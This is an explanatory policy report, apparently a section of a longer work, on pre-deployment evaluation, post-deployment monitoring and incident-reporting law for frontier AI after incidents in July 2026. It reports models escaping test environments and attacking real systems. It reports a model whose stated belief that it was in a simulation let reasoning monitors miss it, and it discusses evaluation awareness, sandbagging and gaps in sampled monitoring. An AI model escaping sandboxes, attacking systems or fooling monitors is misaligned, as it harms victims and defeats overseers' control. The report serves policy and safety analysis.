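On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of another part of the August *Risk Report*, in which Anthropic assessed the danger of its models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". The *Risk Report* covered the period from February to July and included both released and unreleased models, so it was closer to the periodic assessment METR prefers than to a test before one release.

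Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to cause much harm. It thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere. If some misalignment remained, it argued, its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. Several of these claims depend on tests, so evaluation awareness could weaken more than one of them at once.

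Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

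A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities has to be reconsidered each time a stronger model appears. METR had already relied partly on limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident otherwise. Such evidence is useful but not available before deployment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and again agreed with the conclusion while finding that the report did not adequately support it.

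Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. The published text is harsh, which suggests that the veto did not soften it much, but a veto can also discourage reviewers from taking up a subject without readers ever knowing.

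### What an imperfect test is good for

A supporter of evaluation can accept most of these criticisms and still want the tests, because evidence that a model can do something dangerous is much more robust than evidence that it can't. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack, so it had that ability whether or not it recognized that it was being tested, and companies with weak networks had a reason to improve them.

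Tests can also rule out some dangers, at least provisionally. Claude Opus 4.6 had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt and completed half the attack on average. Ten runs without a full success would, on their own, leave open a success rate of up to 26%, but how far the model usually fell short is further evidence that it could not complete the attack reliably. Such evidence is strongest when testers have given the model every advantage and checked for sandbagging. It is weaker for tendencies, because recognising the test is enough to let a model behave well in it.

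Evaluation before deployment also creates a record. AISI has repeated its measurements often enough to revise its estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. OpenAI could notice that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well only because it had earlier results for comparison. After an accident, investigators can use such records to establish what a developer knew when it released the model. Anthropic recommends that testers document their set-up so that others can reproduce the results, which would make the records more useful.

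A weak test may be worse than none if people treat a pass as proof of safety. That risk is mainly a reason to publish what a test could not have detected alongside its result. The Institute for Security and Technology considers evaluation before deployment necessary but argues that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. It drew that lesson from Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review had ended.

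## Who can require an evaluation, and what follows from the result

Barrot asked for evaluation before deployment but did not say who should do it or who would act on a bad result. Existing laws and proposals assign these roles in four main ways.

- **Voluntary early access:** a developer lets a government test a model before release, though no law obliges it to.
- **A duty to test:** the law obliges the developer to evaluate its own model.
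- **Mandatory outside testing or audit:** somebody independent of the developer must examine the model, or the way the developer manages its risks.
- **Certification:** a body with the authority to refuse must approve the model before anyone may sell it.

Certification is the only one of these arrangements that keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it. Under the others, a model goes on sale unless somebody intervenes, so a regulator that is short of staff or unsure what a test result means lets it through by default.

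| Scheme | Who examines the model or developer | Legal force | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Voluntary | None in the order |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Binding EU law | The Commission can intervene, but no approval is needed before sale |
| Illinois audits | An auditor the developer hires | Binding state law, with audits from 2028 | None for the auditor |
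| Dario Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Proposal only | Yes, for the government |
| Paris charter on children, November 2026 | Mostly the companies, according to one press account | Non-binding | None |

### Voluntary access in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework for developers willing to show them models with advanced hacking abilities early. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmarking process. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the public cannot see the threshold.

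A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, and the public may get the model later. *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, describes the scheme as access before public release and leaves out the limited release.

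Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order places no duty on developers. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. A developer can decline to take part, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the agencies find. In this respect the scheme resembles the agreements under which CAISI, the US institute, already tests companies' models.

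In practice, the US government has more leverage than the order suggests. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration invoked national security to block OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models, then allowed the launches once it was satisfied with the companies' safety assurances. Companies that have been through this have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. But when a government blocks launches case by case, developers cannot know in advance what will satisfy it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it based its decision on test results or political judgement.

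### The developer's own duty under the AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), an overview by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. EU law therefore already required evaluation and incident reporting, two of Barrot's four principles, when he spoke.

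Under Article 55, the developer evaluates its own model, and no authority has to approve the result before the model goes on sale. The Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can meet their duties. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which the EU has postponed, do provide for certificates.

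Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, although the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Only the Commission holds these powers, which it exercises through its AI Office, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. National governments, including France's, do not have them. The Commission can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and request that a developer take particular measures. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. In the most serious cases, a developer could be banned from selling its model in the EU, according to AFP (2026).

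The Commission can run its own evaluation to check a developer's results independently. But this is a power to intervene, so the Commission has no reason to use it until it learns of a problem or suspects one.

The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101*, which reproduces the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. In October 2026 Foo, a Reuters journalist, wrote that the Commission's inquiries could lead to fines of up to 7% of turnover, but a table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows that the 7% maximum is for violations of the Act's ban on certain AI practices.

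A developer risks such a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, gives the Commission misleading information, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also consider any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

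The Commission began using its powers in late August, around the time of Barrot's speech. Foo reports that it asked more than 30 AI companies for details of their safety and security measures, and followed up with questions about transparency and copyright. Chinese start-ups also received requests. The Commission did not publish the names, but AFP identifies Anthropic and OpenAI among the recipients and reports that several providers have complied with the Commission's demands. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, was still assessing the answers. A request for information can lead to an investigation, but it is not a finding that a company has done anything wrong.

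Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of the main architects of the Act, doubts that the AI Office has the means to enforce it. He told AFP that the office needs political support, operational autonomy and technical teams that can act quickly. Foreign governments may also restrict access to models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official who spoke anonymously thought this could happen again. The threat of a fine puts pressure on a developer, but it would do little to persuade a government that does not want the model shared.

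### Outside audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois went further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

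The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, applies the audits to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that reached similar capabilities with less computing power would not be covered.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the outcome. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may limit note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

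The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and does not have to test any model. Compliance largely means writing, publishing and following a safety framework, in which the developer defines the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company could set lenient thresholds, keep to them and receive a clean audit. The audit is more useful for catching a company that announces strict tests and then skips them, which outsiders would otherwise find hard to detect.

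The auditor cannot stop a release either. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Even for the smallest company that the audits cover, the maximum first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about publicity, since the report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements.

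From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement is closer to registering a business than to certifying a product, although it looks like a licence.

### A power to block models

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a plan for American legislation that would go further than any of these laws. He published the outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November 2026. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a pace of development that leaves safety work time to keep up.

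Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek trade report. The government could stop a company from training or operating a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company that abandons them can put the public at risk. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the new rules, so passing a test would not protect them in court.

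The reports leave open whether a developer would have to wait for a favourable result before releasing a model, or could release it unless the government intervened. The first arrangement would effectively be certification, while the second would let a release go ahead whenever officials hesitated. Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said in June that the government should be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, which is compatible with either approach.

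OpenAI published a weaker plan eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. Under Anthropic's framework, which the institute compares to the US aviation regulator's work, the government can block or reverse the deployment of models that fail evaluation. The institute also notes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not yet exist, including definitions of thresholds and institutions able to assess models. A stronger regime would depend on these even more, because an official who forbids a release must be able to justify the decision.

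In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the plan's direction but argues that a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. The major developers, he writes, already test their models before release and bring in outsiders. He also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. As evidence he cites Anthropic itself, which wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's law in addition to the policy it had already adopted.

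The plan has no legal force. American legislation on AI has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it. Some think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar responded that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed outlawing "superintelligent" AI.

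### Macron's "pre-certification" and the Paris charter

By November, President Macron was talking about certification. In an interview published on 9 November, he said AI companies would accept "le principe d'un pré-audit et d'une pré-certification" (the principle of a pre-audit and a pre-certification), with a study of their models before children use them. The Swiss radio station RFJ reports that he also promised to promote European regulation and to press the Americans and Canadians to do the same.

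He defended the idea the next day at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on global governance that he founded. According to AFP's *IA générative* (2026), he complained that adults had given children these tools without checking whether the tools were good or bad for them, while ordinary toys had to meet "absolutely colossal" rules. The comparison supports certification, because a manufacturer has to show that a toy is safe before selling it. But a chatbot is harder to certify, because its effect on a child may depend on months of conversation, whereas a toy's hazards, such as small parts or toxic paint, are fairly stable and easy to measure.

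Macron's proposal goes further than anything in the press accounts of Barrot's speech, but its scope is much narrower. It would apply to models that children use, whereas Barrot was concerned with the gravest dangers of AI in general. Most frontier models are not made specifically for children, but many children use products built on them, so the proposal's reach would depend largely on whether it covered general chatbots.

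The charter that followed on 10 November does not create a certificate. AFP describes it as non-binding and says that OpenAI and Anthropic are among its supporters. Signatories promise a high level of safety and privacy by default, tools suited to children's stages of development, and a ban on generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content. They also promise to support a programme of independent research. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) includes an annex on evaluation methods and the communication of results.

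*Enfants et IA* (2026), in Le Courrier de France, reports that the word "certification" does not appear in the charter and that companies do the testing before launch themselves, "lorsque cela est pertinent" (where relevant). AI produces the entire newspaper, so its account deserves some caution. However, AFP's description of the charter as non-binding is consistent with that account, since a non-binding text cannot keep an untested product off the market.

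Governments signed a separate text, the Children First Declaration. Macron said its signatories had agreed that no AI should reach children unless it had been "tested, evaluated and therefore authorised", according to The National's *UAE among dozens of countries to sign AI safety declaration* (2026). But testing doesn't lead directly to authorisation, because somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough. The pledges the newspaper lists are much broader, covering health, nutrition, education, protection and well-being, with results due by 2045.

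France obtained an agreement on frontier models in general, but without certification. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. Representatives of ten companies and six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) signed, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo* (2026). Britain's prime minister and the US Treasury secretary joined the video meeting that day, but neither country is on the newspaper's list. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

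France would struggle to enforce evaluation requirements by itself, because only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The French government set up its own institute, INESIA, in 2025 as a network of existing public bodies, without a separate legal identity or regulatory powers. INESIA can test open-weight models and any others that developers agree to share, and advise ministers on the results. Without regulatory powers, it cannot demand access to a closed model or stop a release.

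### When "before deployment" begins

The July attacks happened during the developers' own tests, so it matters whether a duty to evaluate a model "before deployment" also covers testing and internal use.

In September 2026 four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argued that the AI Act does not apply to research and development or to testing. AFP quoted them as saying this leaves Europeans at the mercy of "expérimentations dangereuses" (dangerous experiments). The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control, such as a cyberattack by a model, affects the EU's internal market. Virkkunen told Reuters the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models.

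The Act's wording supports the four members on the main point. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes them from the Act's scope. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack seems to fit that description closely.

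Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the Commission some support. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a product of its own that is available there. The recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that helps to run a commercial chatbot might therefore fall under the Act. The case is weaker for a research model in a sandbox, and a recital can help to interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them.

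The Commission's position is stronger for models already on the European market, because a developer still has its duties when it runs another test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part in the OpenAI case, was a commercial product, so the same attack could involve both a model that the Act covers and one that it probably does not.

Even if Regnier is right, his reading would give Europeans little protection in advance, because the Act would apply to testing only once a loss of control had occurred. The Commission could then investigate and perhaps punish the developer, but the developer would have had no duty to evaluate its prototype before putting it in the sandbox. If the Commission fined a company over such a case, the Court of Justice could settle which reading is correct.

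Illinois deals with internal use more directly. In the engrossed bill, sending a model to an outside firm mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. But a large developer must review its risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The known harm in the July cases was far smaller, so a developer could have met this duty without considering similar incidents.

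Amodei's proposal would apply earliest, requiring companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own. An assessment before training would come before the kind of test that went wrong in July, but it would have helped in Anthropic's case only if somebody had also checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet.

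## Monitoring after deployment

Barrot's second principle is monitoring after deployment. Monitoring covers what a released model does, including in uses that no tester thought of, whereas evaluation samples its behaviour in advance, in situations that testers chose. Incident reporting also depends on monitoring, because a developer that never looked for incidents could truthfully report for years that it had found none.

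### What developers watch

When a model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, every request and answer passes through systems that can check it. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "malware" and can block an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic combines such automated systems with human review.

Agents need closer monitoring because an innocent instruction can lead to a harmful command. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor its own tests for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

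Some misuse shows up only across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Someone using a stolen company login can send requests that each look ordinary, so developers also watch accounts for unusual patterns over days or weeks.

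Monitoring can also draw on reports from other people. Users, for example, can report kinds of harm that a classifier misses because its designers did not anticipate them. The EU's Code of Practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) among its examples of monitoring. It also suggests looking through software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use a model.

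### What a developer can do about a problem

The mildest response is to block a single answer. A developer can also remove a feature from one account. Anthropic built this option for the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, after pre-launch tests showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic can also slow down, suspend or close an account, though the owner could still open another.

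If the fault lies in the model, the developer can tighten its filters, retrain it, restrict who may use it or withdraw it. Withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's servers is technically easy but commercially much harder, because every customer who has built a product on the model loses access to it. The developer therefore has a reason to try the other measures first.

### Rare events and spot checks

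The rarer a harm is, the more a developer needs to monitor to find it. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the tests ended. When it went back through 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into real systems.

If reviewers had picked 1,000 of those 141,006 runs at random, each of the six would have had about a 0.7% chance of being in the sample. The reviewers would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them.

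| Runs reviewed at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including one particular run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 39% |
| 141,006 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters because four of the six runs attacked the same organisation. Mythos 5 published malicious software in only one run, so reviewers would have needed to read 95% of the transcripts to have a 95% chance of reading that one. The table also assumes that they would have recognised it.

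A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate the rate of something common, such as how often a model is rude to its users. Automated screening of everything is meant to find particular events so that somebody can stop them or warn the victims. These six runs came from tests, but the same arithmetic applies to a released model, which has far more conversations.

Screening everything can produce many false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have produced about 1,400 false alarms alongside the six real cases. Developers deal with this by screening in stages. In its wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that had them.

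A search can also seem complete and still miss things. The July review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that included the fourth incident. Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and they treated this as true. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on incidents it already understood, so the results probably overstate the monitors' performance somewhat.

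### Models that anyone can download

These measures work only when the model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private machine, where the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. They can also retrain their copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the developer takes the model off its website, existing copies keep working.

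This matters for France because its leading AI developer, Mistral AI, publishes such models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that Mistral had given its first models to the world, and that anyone could take them, modify them and deploy them wherever they liked (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He described this as a way of displacing the established companies.

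Monitoring after deployment is in tension with another part of Barrot's speech, in which he warned business leaders about a "kill switch" in foreign hands. An open-weight model is the best protection against one, since nobody can cut off a copy that a company already holds. That also means nobody can recall the copy if it turns out to be dangerous. A government that wants both sovereignty and monitoring has to decide how dangerous a model must be before monitoring matters more than sovereignty.

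Mistral also hosts models for customers, and ConductAtlas reports that its terms allow automated monitoring for abuse on that service, except for customers who have arranged for Mistral to keep no data. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral gives customers tools to observe their own applications, which leaves much of the monitoring to them. He said Mistral claims no say over how the French army finally uses its products, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks.

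Mensch also told the inquiry that Mistral's models could find all the software vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic's Mythos. He was accusing an American competitor of marketing through fear, and he had an obvious interest in saying so. He did not say whether he meant models that anyone can download. If he did, and he was right, people could already use, without supervision, a capability that Anthropic monitors and restricts to approved partners.

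The Code of Practice offers a partial remedy, in which a developer keeps the trained parameters private at first and widens access gradually, depending on what monitoring shows. The developer can then learn from real use before publishing the parameters, which is irreversible, but it will learn nothing about what people do with the model after modifying it. After publication, it can still look for traces of the model in malware and on forums.

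Publishing the parameters also helps safety because researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Defenders can also use such a model when commercial ones refuse to help, as Hugging Face did in July. But if outside researchers find a problem, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so evaluation before release matters more for these models than for any others.

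### Customers who want no records

Banks, hospitals and law firms often have confidentiality duties that make them reluctant to let a supplier store what they type. Many have asked AI developers for zero data retention, which means the developer discards each request after processing it. Classifiers can still check each request during processing, but they cannot compare it with earlier requests that have been discarded.

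In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, because some forms of misuse can be detected only across many requests. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 as a result, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, also declined because it did not want to expose its private test questions, so a rule meant to improve monitoring hindered an independent evaluation.

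Anthropic announced a compromise in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the records.

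An early version came out in late November. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the data for 30 days, and that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversations that triggered it. On some cloud services, the provider runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

OpenAI has been working on similar monitoring. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), it acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Its system sends OpenAI the type of suspicious activity detected but not the content, and OpenAI can use this information when deciding whether to act against a customer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) adds that customers can investigate an alert themselves and appeal.

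Sending the details to the customer works well if the customer is the victim, as when a thief uses a bank's login, but badly if the customer, or the employee who handles the alerts, is misusing the model. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and its power to enforce its rules still apply to all traffic, which limits this risk, but they do not replace a person who can read the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to find staff to deal with the alerts. It also notes that Anthropic did not disclose how long a period its systems analyse at once, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space their steps to escape notice.

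The DeepLearning.AI article questions both companies' privacy claims. Software written by the developer must decrypt the records to scan them, so a promise that employees cannot see the data is weaker than a promise that the developer's systems cannot. When the article appeared, neither company had disclosed its criteria for unsafe use or published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic has since given more details, but mostly about where the data is kept and who receives the alerts.

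Until the new system reaches them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic's reasoning implies that some sophisticated attacks through those accounts would go undetected.

### What the EU asks for and what outsiders can check

The AI Act's duties to reduce systemic risks and track serious incidents are hard to meet without monitoring, which is also an explicit commitment in the Code of Practice. Signatories agree to gather information about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release, and to monitor it in any of their own products that use it. If they conclude that the model's risks are no longer acceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary".

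Developers must also keep their safety report to the AI Office up to date. For their most capable models, they must submit a new version at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged or a stronger one is about to replace it. They must also complete a new risk assessment before releasing any change that would materially alter what a model can do. That would help with the problem AISI met when a newer version of Mythos Preview turned out to be stronger under the same name.

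The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is not listed. The Commission can seek a model's recall whether or not its developer signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the Code, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than one already judged safe. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

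These evaluators can send a forbidden request and see whether the developer's system blocks it. The Code does not entitle them to records of customer activity, so they cannot tell how many such requests get through in a given month. METR has wider access for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, including transcripts from outside the period under investigation and staff who may share confidential information. But Anthropic granted that access by contract, initially for eight weeks, and the incidents all happened in tests.

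Better technology might let outsiders check monitoring without reading private conversations. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses remote attestation, in which a computer produces cryptographic evidence of which software it is running. An auditor could use this to confirm that a developer's monitoring program was running and had not been altered. The auditor would still have to find out how well the program caught misuse, and would have to check again after every software update, which Tetali counts among the unsolved problems.

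## What counts as an incident and how fast it must be reported

The press accounts of Barrot's speech don't explain how incident reporting, his third principle, would work. Legislators who want to require it have to decide which events count, whether to include near misses, when the reporting period starts, whom the developer must tell, and what the public gets to see. The EU, California and New York have made different choices. Under the California and New York laws, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

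California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's reporting duty already applied during the July attacks, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Applying the three laws to those attacks is therefore partly hypothetical.

### The legal definitions

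Both American laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define it in the same way, as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
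- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

Catastrophic risk has the same threshold as in Illinois (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The model must also have either given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

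The AI Act has a lower threshold, particularly for damage that injures nobody. Its definition of a "serious incident", reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

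The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Code, available on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, also lists a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Act's definition does not mention.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
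|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
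| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | The Code does not require publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, with limits of 2, 10 and 15 days, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code.

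### Whether the July attacks would qualify

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage is far below a billion dollars, so only the deception category in the American laws could apply. Within days of OpenAI's first notice, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each element of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

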